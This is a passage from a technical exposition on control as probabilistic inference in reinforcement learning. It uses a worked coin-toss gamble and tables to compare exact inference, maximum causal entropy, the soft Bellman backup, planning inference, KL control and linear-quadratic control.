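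The argument works when the agent doesn't know something it can learn. In a modified gamble, the risky action either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. Over ten rounds, it can try the risky action once and stay with it only if it pays. Half the time this earns 10, and half the time it earns 0 followed by nine safe payoffs, or 5.4. The average is 7.7, against 6 for playing safe throughout. With a coin known to be fair, the agent learns nothing from trying the risky action, and one try followed by nine safe payoffs earns 5.9 on average.

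The odds and the log-expectation value are the same in both versions on the first round. But a UCB method's optimism shrinks as evidence comes in, while the log-expectation backup at λ = 5 would still give the fair coin a value of 0.863 after a million tosses. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) argues that the popular version of control as inference leaves out *epistemic* uncertainty, the kind that more data could remove, and shows the resulting algorithms doing poorly on simple tasks. According to *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023), agents that act on that version's posteriors can take exponentially long to solve even small problems.

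Later work applies the optimism to what the agent doesn't yet know. *EUBRL* (2025) adds a variable for whether the agent is uncertain, so the agent explores when it knows little and relies on its reward estimates when it knows enough. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) trains neural networks to estimate both a value and its epistemic uncertainty. Its algorithm, DEVOTE, outperformed strong exploration methods on a range of benchmarks.

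The most direct test is in *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026), which studies bandits whose arms each have a hidden average that drifts over time and payoffs that are noisy readings of that average. Both drift and noise make an agent less certain. Piray proves that the value of exploring an arm never falls as its drift increases and never rises as its noise increases. The noise result holds because an agent with clean readings could always add random noise to them and copy the agent with noisy readings, so the noisy arm cannot offer more useful information.

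He then derives an exploration rule, CAUSE, from control as inference by replacing the exponential with an S-shaped curve. He tests each rule in 1,000 simulated runs of 200 steps with four arms. The scores below are regret, the shortfall against an agent that knows the hidden averages, so lower is better.

| Rule | Arms differ in both | Arms differ mainly in noise | Arms differ mainly in drift |
|---|---|---|---|
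| CAUSE (S-shaped label) | 39 | 74 | 103 |
| UCB, usual setting | 47 | 100 | 139 |
| Never explore | 59 | 85 | 323 |
| Exponential label | 164 | 197 | 551 |

The standard exponential label does worse than never exploring in all three settings. In the setting where noise is the main difference, even UCB with its usual exploration constant does worse than never exploring. UCB does better with a smaller constant and ties with CAUSE in the other two settings, but no constant that Piray tried lets it match CAUSE in this one.

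These results count against the exponential label as an exploration method, but they don't measure the attraction to luck in the running gamble. Piray's exponential agent ranks arms by the hidden average it infers after conditioning, and the noise in the next payoff cancels out of that calculation. If it had ranked them by their probability of success, that noise would have added its own bonus. The agent fails mainly because it explores far too much, adding 20 times the variance of its estimate to each arm's score. Piray tests only one reward scale for this agent. A smaller scale would shrink the bonus in proportion and might recover much of the loss, but the agent would still give the same bonus for a given amount of uncertainty, whether it came from drift or noise.

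## Holding the dynamics fixed with causal entropy and variational inference

Exact inference favours gambles because it treats the environment's random transitions as if the agent could influence them. Brian Ziebart and his co-authors asked which kind of randomness a model of behaviour should count. Levine started from the trajectory posterior and looked for the closest distribution that an agent could produce. Both arrived at the same fix, a backup that averages over next states as usual and softens only the choice of action.

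### Random actions and random outcomes

The *entropy* of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over outcomes x drawn from it. It is zero when one outcome is certain. When all outcomes are equally likely, it is the logarithm of their number. The entropy of the distribution over whole trajectories is the *trajectory entropy*. A trajectory's probability is a product of policy factors and dynamics factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and with a known starting state the entropy splits in two:

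trajectory entropy = sum over steps of the average entropy of p(s' | s, a) + sum over steps of the average entropy of π(a | s)

The second sum is the *causal entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the actions are to someone who knows, at each step, what the agent knew when it chose. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) write out this split and warn that maximizing the total entropy favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

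If the agent in the gamble ignores the payoffs and maximizes only causal entropy, it takes each action half the time. If it maximizes trajectory entropy instead, it makes all three trajectories (safe, risky and won, risky and lost) equally likely, so it takes the risky action two thirds of the time. It favors the risky action because each toss adds log 2 to the trajectory entropy. If the risky action rolled a six-sided die instead, there would be seven trajectories and the agent would roll the die 86% of the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this extra reward for the environment's randomness "bonus entropy".

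Some researchers include the bonus deliberately. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) maximize trajectory entropy so that an agent without rewards explores widely. They show that this is the same as maximizing causal entropy and adding a bonus at each step equal to the entropy of the transition that follows the agent's action.

Unpredictable outcomes are not always informative, though. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), an agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. One action leads to a state that shows which one, and the other leads to either of two states at random, whichever world the agent is in. An agent that spreads its visits over the states as evenly as possible always takes the random action and learns nothing. An agent that maximizes trajectory entropy takes the random action with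 probability two thirds, as in the gamble.

### Ziebart's path model and its revision

Causal entropy entered this field through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Many reward functions and policies fit the same records. To choose among them, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, picked the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match the observed averages of certain features, such as miles driven on each type of road. In a deterministic environment, this makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

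Ziebart et al. (2008) fitted their model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It predicted the drivers' routes better than the other models they tested. But they had modelled the road network as deterministic, so the test couldn't reveal any problem with how the model handles luck.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" handles random transitions, in principle, by drawing the outcome of every action in advance, solving the resulting deterministic problem, and averaging over the draws. This usually takes too much computation, so the paper assumes that the randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that the normalizing constant is the same for every draw. The resulting approximation weights each path by its transition probabilities times the exponential of its reward, which is Levine's trajectory posterior. Its backward pass is the log-expectation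 backup.

Both versions go wrong in the gamble. At λ = 5, the full version takes the risky action 88% of the time in draws where the coin will win and 5% of the time in draws where it will lose. This describes an agent that sees the coin before betting and wins 95% of its bets, even though its average risky share of 46% looks reasonable. The approximation is valid only if the two draws have equal normalizing constants. The constants are about 168 and 21, and treating them as equal raises the risky share to 79%.

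Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, extended the approach to stochastic dynamics, with preliminary experiments on how people use their time. The full revision came a year later. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, objected that conditional entropy methods assume that all the later states are available from the start. They replaced ordinary conditioning with *causal conditioning*, in which an action may depend only on what came before it:

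P(actions ‖ states) = P(a1 | s1) × P(a2 | s1, a1, s2) × P(a3 | s1, a1, s2, a2, s3) × …

Under ordinary conditioning, every factor would also depend on future states. In the gamble, the final state reveals which action the agent took, so the entropy of the actions given all the states is zero under any policy, but the causal entropy is log 2 for a policy that chooses each of the two actions with equal probability.

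Maximizing causal entropy with the dynamics given, again subject to matching the observed features, produces a recursion that uses the plain average of the next states' values. Ziebart and colleagues also prove that, among predictors that see only what has happened so far, theirs has the smallest worst-case log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the actions that occur. Models that maximize another entropy and then average out the future don't have this guarantee.

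They tried the method on a simulated helicopter with five imperfect demonstrations of hovering. Measured by the true costs, the controller that was optimal for the inferred costs did at least as well as the demonstrations, while a controller from an older method, maximum margin planning, did poorly. Because the comparison was not with the 2008 path model, the result supports the approach as a whole more than the switch to causal entropy.

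Switching to causal entropy also has a computational advantage. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) notes that maximizing causal entropy can be posed as a convex problem, which has no inferior local optima, whereas maximizing the full entropy is nonconvex. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the maximum causal entropy principle to models of very large populations of interacting agents.

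### The variational derivation

Levine reaches the same recursion through *variational inference*, which approximates a difficult distribution by the nearest member of a more convenient family. Here, the difficult distribution is the posterior over trajectories. Before normalization, it is

p(τ, all yes) = p(s1) × π0(a1 | s1) × p(s2 | s1, a1) × π0(a2 | s2) × … × exp(λ × return of τ)

The convenient family contains the trajectory distributions that an agent can produce by choosing a policy π in the real environment:

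q(τ) = p(s1) × π(a1 | s1) × p(s2 | s1, a1) × π(a2 | s2) × …

Only the π factors are free to vary. Writing the posterior as p(τ, all yes) / P(all yes) in the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = log P(all yes) + E_q[log q(τ) − log p(τ, all yes)]

Each dynamics factor in q(τ) also appears in p(τ, all yes), so their logarithms cancel on every trajectory. The policy, the prior and the rewards remain:

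KL(q ‖ posterior) = log P(all yes) − E_q[sum over steps of λ × r(s, a) − log( π(a | s) / π0(a | s) )]

Since log P(all yes) doesn't depend on π, the policy that minimizes the divergence maximizes the second average. If the prior is uniform over the same number of actions at every step, −log(π/π0) averages to the entropy of the actions minus a constant. Dividing by λ then gives the objective

expected return + (1/λ) × causal entropy

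To solve the problem, start at the last step. There, the average of λr − log(π/π0) equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π0 exp(λr)/Z), where Z is the number that makes the probabilities π0 exp(λr)/Z sum to 1. The best policy makes this divergence zero, which leaves log Z as the value of the state. One step earlier, the agent cannot choose among the next states, so their values enter as an average under the true dynamics. In units of reward, the recursion is

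Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s')]

V(s) = (1/λ) log [sum over a of π0(a | s) × exp(λ × Q(s, a))]

π(a | s) = π0(a | s) × exp(λ × (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

This is the *soft Bellman backup*. The first line has the form of the ordinary Bellman backup, and the second is a soft maximum over actions, which approaches the largest Q as λ grows. Because V includes a penalty for departing from the prior, Q and V are not plain expected returns.

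The soft backup no longer values random outcomes as if the agent could choose them. Under exact inference at λ = 5, the agent preferred the coin toss to a fork where it could see which of four branches paid 1. The soft backup values the fork at 0.727 and the toss at 0.5, so the agent takes the fork 76% of the time.

### The bound and its gap

The same objective comes from *Jensen's inequality*, according to which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

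log P(all yes) = log E_q[p(τ, all yes) / q(τ)] ≥ E_q[log( p(τ, all yes) / q(τ) )]

The right side is λ times the objective, up to the constant from the uniform prior. So the agent is raising a lower bound on the log-probability of success, and the gap between the two sides is the divergence that the derivation started with. It has one part for actions and one for outcomes:

gap = E_q[sum over steps of KL(π ‖ posterior policy)] + E_q[sum over steps of KL(true dynamics ‖ posterior dynamics)]

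In the gamble at λ = 5, the smallest possible gap is 1.08, of which 0.39 comes from the actions and 0.68 from the coin. Copying the posterior's actions would remove the 0.39. But the agent would then toss the coin 78.8% of the time, and each toss adds 1.81 because the true odds are so different from the posterior odds, so the total gap would rise to 1.43. The closest match to the posterior trajectories therefore uses different actions from the posterior.

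### The gamble with the true odds

With the dynamics fixed, the value of the risky action is its mean, 0.5, at every λ, and the odds in favour of the safe action are exp(0.1λ) to 1.

| Reward scale λ | Risky share, exact inference | Risky share, dynamics fixed | Average return, dynamics fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 47.5% | 0.552 |
| 5 | 78.8% | 37.8% | 0.562 |
| 10 | 96.5% | 26.9% | 0.573 |
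| 50 | 100% | 0.7% | 0.599 |

Raising λ now makes the agent more decisive without making it more reckless, and in the limit it always chooses the safe option. Errors also no longer build up over an episode. If the agent chooses once between ten safe payoffs and ten risky ones at λ = 5, it favours the safe course by 148 to 1, whereas exact inference favoured the risky course by about 500,000 to 1.

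### Whether a regularized objective is good enough

At λ = 5, the agent still takes the worse action 37.8% of the time because it maximizes expected return plus a bonus rather than expected return alone. The bonus can also distort earlier choices when some actions lead to more options than others. With a plain entropy bonus at λ = 5, an action that leads to 21 worthless options has a value of (1/5) log 21, or 0.61, which is more than a certain return of 0.6. Measuring randomness by the divergence from a uniform prior removes this incentive to seek worthless options, but it penalizes precise choices. A fork where one of 14 branches returns 1 and the rest return 0 is then worth less than the coin toss, although an agent that can see the branches could get 1 every time.

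Levine answers that the bonus can be made arbitrarily small, and that the solution approaches the ordinary optimum as the bonus shrinks. The loss in expected return is also bounded at any given λ. The agent could have chosen the ordinary optimum, so the expected return it gives up can't exceed the bonus it receives. With k actions at each step and a plain entropy bonus, the loss is at most (log k)/λ per step. In the gamble at λ = 5, this bound is 0.139 and the actual loss is 0.038.

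*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers another reading of the objective, in which the regularized problem is equivalent to maximizing plain expected reward with a cap on the average KL divergence from a policy that acts at random. The agent maximizes only reward but has to stay somewhat random. This is a reasonable description of a person who makes mistakes, which is what inverse reinforcement learning needs, but it is less attractive for a controller that could pick the best action.

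### Where the constraint comes from

Bayes' rule does not require the dynamics to stay fixed. Levine concedes that fixing them by hand is a slightly unsatisfying departure from the framework of probabilistic graphical models, but he argues that it amounts to *structured* variational inference, in which analysts routinely restrict the form of the approximation.

This reply is only partly convincing. Analysts usually restrict the variational family to make a calculation feasible, and a wider family would give a better answer. Here, a family that let the dynamics vary would match the posterior perfectly and bring the gambling back. The restriction is needed because the agent does not control the dynamics, a fact the posterior does not contain. Ziebart's derivation has the better claim to being principled, because it starts with the order in which the agent learns things.

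The cancellation also depends on including the dynamics in the target. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) observes that including them removes any motive for curiosity, so the agent explores only by varying its actions. It suggests removing the dynamics from the target so that the agent also seeks varied inputs. When the odds are already known, this amounts to adding trajectory entropy to the reward. In the gamble at λ = 5, the agent would go back to tossing the coin 55% of the time.

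### An agent that doesn't know the environment

The derivation assumes that the agent knows the dynamics and the rewards. When the agent has to learn them, a common shortcut is to use its current average estimates. This stops the agent from counting on luck, but it also leaves out what the agent could still learn.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* illustrates this with a single repeated choice. One action always gives a reward of 1, and another always gives either 2 or −2, but the agent doesn't know which. All the others give slightly less than 1. If 2 and −2 are equally likely and there are more than a few rounds, the best plan is to try the unknown action once. At worst, the agent gets 3 less than it could have in that round, and afterward it knows which action is best. But the unknown action's average reward is 0, so the plug-in method ranks it last.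 With ten actions and λ = 5, the method would try it about once in 1,300 rounds. Exact inference would exponentiate the two possible rewards before averaging them, and so would try the unknown action about 89% of the time. However, it would be just as likely to choose an action whose reward was decided by a new coin toss each round, even though trying that action would give the agent no useful information.

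The problem grows with the length of the task. In a chain of states from *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, the last state gives a reward of either 1 or −1, which is the same in every episode, and the two values have equal prior probability. The agent can move right for a tiny penalty or leave without one. Since the average reward at the end is 0, soft Q-learning, an algorithm based on the soft Bellman backup, moves right about half the time at each state. With 20 states, it would need about half a million episodes to reach the end once, while the best plan reaches it in the first episode.

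The remedy proposed there still conditions on an event, but a different one. It replaces the optimality variable and its exponential probability with the probability, under the agent's beliefs, that the truly best policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. In the chain, moving right is optimal only if the end gives a reward of 1. Once the agent has moved right, conditioning on having acted optimally so far makes it keep going, and it reaches the end in two episodes on average. In the running gamble, where the agent knows the odds, the safe action is optimal with probability 1, so the method always chooses it.

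These probabilities are intractable to compute in most cases, so the paper approximates them with an algorithm called VAPOR, which adjusts its optimism separately for each state and action and finishes the chain in one episode. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* recommends K-learning, a smaller change to the standard framework that also provably explores well. Both papers acknowledge that the standard methods perform well where exploration is not the main difficulty. Their objection doesn't affect the derivation for a known environment, but it does rule out treating the resulting probabilities as an agent's beliefs about which action is best.

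### Risk attitude as a setting

Fixing the dynamics does not make an agent risk-neutral by itself, because the choice of KL divergence matters as well. The measure that Ito and Kashima use in its place, while still holding the dynamics at their true values, is the *Rényi divergence*:

D(q ‖ p) = (1/η) log E_q[(q(τ) / p(τ))^η]

As η approaches 0, this becomes the KL divergence. The dynamics factors cancel in the ratio just as before, but the rewards now sit inside an exponential when the average is taken. The action side of the soft backup stays the same, and the value of the next state becomes −(1/(ηλ)) log E[exp(−ηλV(s'))] in units of reward. Positive η makes the agent cautious, and negative η makes it seek risk. The results for the gamble at λ = 5 are:

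| η | Value of the risky action | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (limit, exact posterior) | 0.863 | 78.8% |
| −0.5 | 0.754 | 68.4% |
| 0 (limit, KL divergence) | 0.500 | 37.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.246 | 14.5% |
| 1 | 0.137 | 9.0% |

Ito and Kashima derive risk-sensitive versions of two standard learning algorithms from this formulation, with only minor changes to each.

The strength of the risk attitude depends on η multiplied by λ, however, so the risk setting is not fully independent of the reward scale. Raising λ to make the agent more decisive also strengthens its risk attitude, whether cautious or risk-seeking. To change only the decisiveness, a designer has to divide η by the same factor that multiplies λ, unless η is already 0.

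## When inference and optimal control give the same answer

Some problems don't need the dynamics to be held fixed by hand, because ordinary inference already finds the optimal plan, policy or value. These problems differ by the kind of inference, since researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations.

### Four kinds of inference

Each calculation weights a trajectory by its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of λ times its return. *Marginal inference* sums the weights of all trajectories to find the probability of each action. This is the exact inference that produces the log-expectation backup. *Maximum a posteriori* (MAP) inference picks the single trajectory with the largest weight. *Marginal MAP* inference picks the sequence of actions with the largest total weight, summed over the possible states. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024),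 in *What type of inference is planning?*, proposed *planning inference*, which picks the policy with the largest total weight, so that later actions can depend on the states the agent reaches.

In a variant of the gamble that separates them, the risky action leads to one of two rooms with equal chance. The left door pays 1 in the first room, the right door pays 1 in the second, and the other doors pay nothing. The agent can see which room it is in before choosing a door, so it can always get 1, which beats the safe 0.6. If it had to choose before seeing the room, it would win half the time, as with the coin.

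Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues put all four calculations in one form. Each looks for the distribution q over trajectories that maximizes

(1/λ) × ( E_q[log-probability of the states under the dynamics + λ × return] + entropy term )

and only the entropy term differs. Write D for the entropy of the next state given the state and action, A for the entropy of the action given the state, and H(a) for the entropy of the action when one ignores the state. All three are entropies under q, and the entropy term sums the entries below over the steps. The last two columns give the value of the risky action at λ = 0.5.

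| Type of inference | Entropy at each step | Coin toss | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, uniform prior over k actions | D + A − log k | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| MAP | 0 | −0.386 | −0.386 |
| Marginal MAP | D + A − H(a) | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Planning | D | 0.562 | 1 |
| True expected return of the best policy | | 0.5 | 1 |

When there are two rooms, only planning inference takes the risky action. Marginal inference avoids it because it assumes the agent will pick a door at random, and marginal MAP avoids it because it commits to a door before the agent sees the room. The action terms in marginal MAP, A − H(a), equal the negative mutual information between state and action, so they penalize the agent for reacting to what it sees.

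MAP scores an action by only one of its possible outcomes, so having many good outcomes doesn't raise the score. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely states, each with a reward of 1. At λ = 5, MAP would value this action at 1 − (log 100)/5, or about 0.08, even though the reward of 1 is certain. It would rank the action below one that always leads to the same state with a reward of 0.6.

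Planning inference avoids these errors because it optimizes the policy. Each trajectory's weight includes the policy's action probabilities as factors, and the best policy has the same action probabilities as q. The average log-probability of its actions is −A, which cancels the A in the ordinary entropy. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) lists the same change as an entropy correction to marginal inference. According to *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025), the paper's method for computing corrected objectives locally also applies to planning.

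But planning inference still overvalues the coin toss. At λ = 5 it would value the toss at 0.863 and always choose it, as a risk-seeking controller does. Its policy maximizes the expected exponential utility of the return, and it also maximizes expected return only under further conditions.

In an ordinary problem with a manageable number of states, one can solve planning inference exactly by working backwards, but marginal MAP is intractable even though it doesn't account for what the agent will learn.

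### How much the type of inference matters in practice

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 random problems with four time steps, two actions and a reward of 1 for reaching a particular condition at the end. The problems were small enough to compute the exact answer for each type of inference. The researchers compared these answers with those from *value belief propagation* (VBP), an approximate form of planning inference for problems with too many states to list. When transitions were very random, VBP estimated values more accurately and chose better first actions than the exact versions of the other three types. When transitions were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better than VBP, because VBP's approximation errors then mattered more than the type of inference.

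This experiment tests how well a method can react, but not whether it favors luck. If every return is 0 or 1, exp(λ × return) is a linear function of the return, so planning inference maximizes the probability of success at any λ. The experiment uses a single reward partly to allow comparison between methods that use different values of λ.

They also used six domains from the 2011 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, with ten problems in each, 40 steps per episode and 30 simulations per problem. Four domains scored below 0.05 on a scale from 0 (deterministic transitions) to 1 (completely random transitions), and in these VBP was competitive with the best existing methods. The other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin, scored 0.18 and 0.23. There VBP clearly outperformed SOGBOFA-LC, an approximate marginal MAP planner from a line of work that took second place in the 2018 competition.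 This comparison isolates the effect of the type of inference less well than the first, because the planners also differ in their approximations. None of the domains was as random as the synthetic problems in which VBP did best.

The largest gap comes from a problem designed to produce one. An agent has to be at a goal location at the last step, and it controls a dial with settings from 0 to 5. At 5 it can move to any location, but the right move depends on where it is, and waiting at the goal sends it to a random location. Turning the dial to 0 makes every move lead to the goal but cuts the reward from 1 to 0.33. VBP left the dial at 5, waited elsewhere and moved to the goal at the end, for a reward of 1. The marginal MAP planner spent its first five actions turning the dial down and got 0.33, even though it replanned at every step. A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13. According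 to the paper, the gap between VBP and marginal MAP can be made arbitrarily large, so the example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

### Deterministic dynamics

If each action has only one possible outcome and the agent knows its starting state, q has to follow the true dynamics, because any other transition has a log-probability of minus infinity. The agent can foresee every state it will reach, so choosing actions in response to those states can't improve on a fixed plan. MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all find the same plan, with the highest possible return, at every λ. Levine presents the MAP version as a form of ordinary trajectory optimization.

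Marginal inference gives a policy instead of a plan. When the dynamics are deterministic, conditioning on success can't change the outcomes of actions, so the posterior policy exactly maximizes expected return plus 1/λ times the causal entropy. The 78.8% share that the posterior gives the risky action at λ = 5 is therefore sound at the fork with two visible branches, but not for the coin toss. The policy comes close to maximizing expected return alone only when λ is large. When λ is below about 0.82, the posterior at the fork still favours the safe action, because under the uniform prior the agent chooses a branch at random.

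In a deterministic environment, the posterior is optimal without a large λ if a trajectory's weight is 1 when it reaches a goal and 0 otherwise. Conditioning then removes every action that makes the goal unreachable, so an agent that follows the posterior policy always reaches the goal, provided the behaviour policy sometimes does. This does not hold for graded rewards, because the posterior then gives some probability to actions that lead to second-best outcomes.

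Early planners also applied the MAP approach to problems involving chance. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a 2003 method by Attias fixes the start, the goal and the total time, then takes the most probable sequence of actions. The user has to choose the total time somewhat arbitrarily, and the sequence doesn't maximize expected return.

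A deterministic planner can also be used with *determinization in hindsight*, which draws all the chance outcomes in advance, as the full version of Ziebart's 2008 path model does. Because the coin's result is then available when the planner chooses a bet, it would value the original gamble at 0.8, although no real policy has an expected return above 0.6.

### Letting λ fall to zero

Planning inference also matches ordinary control when outcomes are random, if λ approaches zero from above. Combining D with the log-probabilities of the dynamics turns its objective into

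E_q[return] − (1/λ) × E_q[sum over steps of KL(q's dynamics ‖ true dynamics)]

The second term penalizes belief in better odds than the real ones. As λ falls, this penalty grows without limit, and in the limit the believed odds must equal the real ones. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the problem then becomes a standard linear program for maximizing expected return. The policy and its value both match the optimal ones.

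In the running gamble, planning inference always takes the safe action once λ is below about 0.82. If the risky action won with probability 0.59, its mean would be only slightly below 0.6, and λ would have to be below about 0.08. No single value of λ is small enough for every problem. Setting λ to zero caused numerical difficulties in the researchers' main competition tests, so they used a small positive value.

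Marginal inference gains nothing from this limit, because there λ also sets how decisively the agent chooses. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues separate the attitude to luck from the decisiveness by choosing the policy that maximizes

(1/λ) log E[exp(λ × (return − α × sum over steps of log π(a | s)))]

where α sets how much the agent values random actions. With α = 1/λ, this is marginal inference. As α approaches zero it becomes planning inference. If λ approaches zero and α stays where it is, the objective becomes expected return plus α times the causal entropy, which is the objective of the soft Bellman backup. For α up to 1/λ, this is the risk-seeking half of Ito and Kashima's family, with η = −αλ.

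### When the agent really can change the odds

Exact inference acts as if the agent could alter the dynamics at a price measured in KL divergence. For some problems this is simply true. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, study a class of problems introduced by Emanuel Todorov in which the agent doesn't choose from a list of actions. It chooses the transition probabilities themselves. Left alone, the system follows its *passive dynamics* p0, and the agent pays for moving away from them:

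total cost = E_p[state costs] + KL(p ‖ p0)

where p is the distribution over trajectories that the agent produces. The total cost is lowest for

p(τ) = p0(τ) × exp(−state costs of τ) / Z

and the lowest cost is −log Z, with Z the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the trajectory posterior, and the agent can carry it out in full. Because the agent controls the transitions, the plan, the policy, the value and the predicted outcomes all coincide with the optimal ones. One backward pass through the messages solves the problem. Researchers call such problems *linearly solvable*, because the Bellman equation becomes linear when one writes it in terms of exponentiated costs.

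In the gamble, suppose the passive dynamics are an even split between the actions followed by a fair coin toss, and the agent can change both the split and the coin's odds, subject to a penalty. With λ = 5, the optimal agent plays safe 21.2% of the time, wins the toss 78.3% of the time and loses it 0.5% of the time. Its average return is 0.910, or 0.772 after subtracting a penalty of 0.138 for changing the odds. If it always took the risky action and biased the coin as well as possible, it would get only 0.724 after the penalty, because abandoning the even split is also penalized. Choosing randomly between the actions is therefore optimal here, although it is a flaw when the goal is plain expected return.

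Real systems fit this description when control and noise act through the same channel. In *path integral control*, the continuous-time version described by Kappen and colleagues, the agent can add a push u only where random noise already pushes the system. The penalty for the push is proportional to u² divided by the noise variance, so it is smaller where the noise is stronger. According to *Optimal Control via Combined Inference and Numerical Optimization* (2021), the central assumption of KL control is that all the randomness in the dynamics comes from noise on the control input. A boat whose only disturbance is a shaky rudder could satisfy this assumption, but gusts that push the boat in directions the rudder can't would violate it.

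Kappen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a hare alone or a more valuable stag together. In a small version, two hunters have four moves on a 5 × 5 grid, with hares worth 2 in the corners and a stag worth 10 in the middle. When the penalty for deviating from a random walk is large relative to the value of the prey, each hunter goes for a hare. When the penalty is small, they cooperate on the stag. Kappen and colleagues also apply the method to stacking blocks, using approximate inference, in one case with 40 blocks on 8 positions over 80 steps. Neither environment adds randomness, because the passive dynamics consist only of random moves that the agents could have chosen. The examples show that the method can handle large problems more than they test the assumption about noise.

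Many control problems lie outside this class. If someone specifies the controlled dynamics and the cost of each action separately, there may be no passive dynamics for which the cost is a KL divergence. Continuous states and actions also cause difficulty in practice. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen, 2014) handles them by learning a smaller set of hidden discrete states and solving the KL problem there. The paper applies this method to several robot motor control tasks.

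### One reward event at a random time

Toussaint and Storkey match expected return without letting the agent change the odds. Their construction changes what counts as success. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ shrinks the reward at step t by γ to the power t. First draw a stopping time T, with probability (1 − γ) × γ^T. Then run the policy until T, and draw one yes-or-no reward event whose probability is the reward at that step. Over all the possible stopping times,

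P(reward event | π) = (1 − γ) × expected discounted return of π

The rewards add because the episode stops at a random step, whereas requiring a separate "yes" at every step would make them multiply. If the episode is equally likely to stop at either of two steps, rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 give a success probability of 0.5, and so do rewards of 1 and 0. The probability of the single success event therefore reflects the return of the whole episode, even though the event can be drawn without observing that return.

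Toussaint and Storkey search for the policy that makes the event most probable, rather than conditioning on this label once. They use expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between computing the posterior over trajectories, given the current policy and the reward event, and updating the policy. The standard update sets the new policy to the action posterior, which is proportional to π × Q, so each update is a round of success conditioning. In the gamble example, each update multiplies the odds of the safe action by 1.2. Toussaint and Storkey prefer to choose the action with the highest Q, which makes the method equivalent to *policy iteration*, a standard algorithm for finding the policy with the highest expected return.

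They tested the method on a 100 × 100 maze where moves went astray with probability 0.2. In states the agent was likely to visit, its policy matched those from two standard algorithms. The method also needed fewer evaluations of the dynamics, because it can use the starting state to skip states the agent is unlikely to reach. They warn against overstating this advantage, since one could add similar shortcuts to the standard algorithms. A longer report, *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006), applies the approach to agents that can't observe the full state.

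Kappen and colleagues compare this construction with their own, KL control. Toussaint and Storkey's method allows any reward that depends on the state and action, while KL control requires a particular control cost. But KL control finds the answer in a single backward pass instead of repeated rounds. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues would call the EM method planning as learning rather than inference, since it adjusts the parameters of a model. Their objection is about terminology, but it concerns an essential step, the maximization over policies. The algorithm uses the posterior to improve a policy, and repeats this until it can't improve the policy further.

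### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Control theory's best-known link with inference concerns systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. A one-dimensional example shows what the link covers. A vehicle is at distance x from the centre of its lane. The driver applies a correction u, and random noise w with variance v shifts the vehicle further:

x' = x + u + w

The cost is ½ru² for the correction plus ½cx'² for ending up off-centre. To minimize expected cost, the driver chooses u to minimize

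½ru² + ½c(x + u)² + ½cv

The noise adds ½cv whatever the driver does, so it doesn't affect the choice. The best correction is u = −Kx, where the *gain* K is c/(r + c).

Exact inference weights each outcome by exp(−λ × cost). With a flat prior over u, averaging over the noise replaces c with

c / (1 + λcv)

in the formula for the gain. The noise now matters, and more noise means a weaker correction. With r = c = λ = v = 1, the average correction under the posterior is a third of the distance instead of half. Given success, the posterior also expects the noise to push the vehicle back by another third. In reality the noise is as likely to push the wrong way.

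Watson and colleagues describe the same dependence on noise in Jacobson's risk-sensitive controller. In this Gaussian setting, the average posterior action equals the risk-seeking controller's action. Averaging over actions instead of taking the best one changes only a constant here.

The effect persists over many steps. If every step also costs ½x², the coefficient c for the remaining cost follows

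c now = 1 + 1 / (1/c next + 1/r) when minimizing expected cost

c now = 1 + 1 / (1/c next + 1/r + λv) under exact inference

With r = λ = 1, the gains are:

| Noise variance v | One step, expected cost | One step, exact inference | Long run, expected cost | Long run, exact inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.618 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.618 | 0.366 |
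| 4 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.618 | 0.171 |

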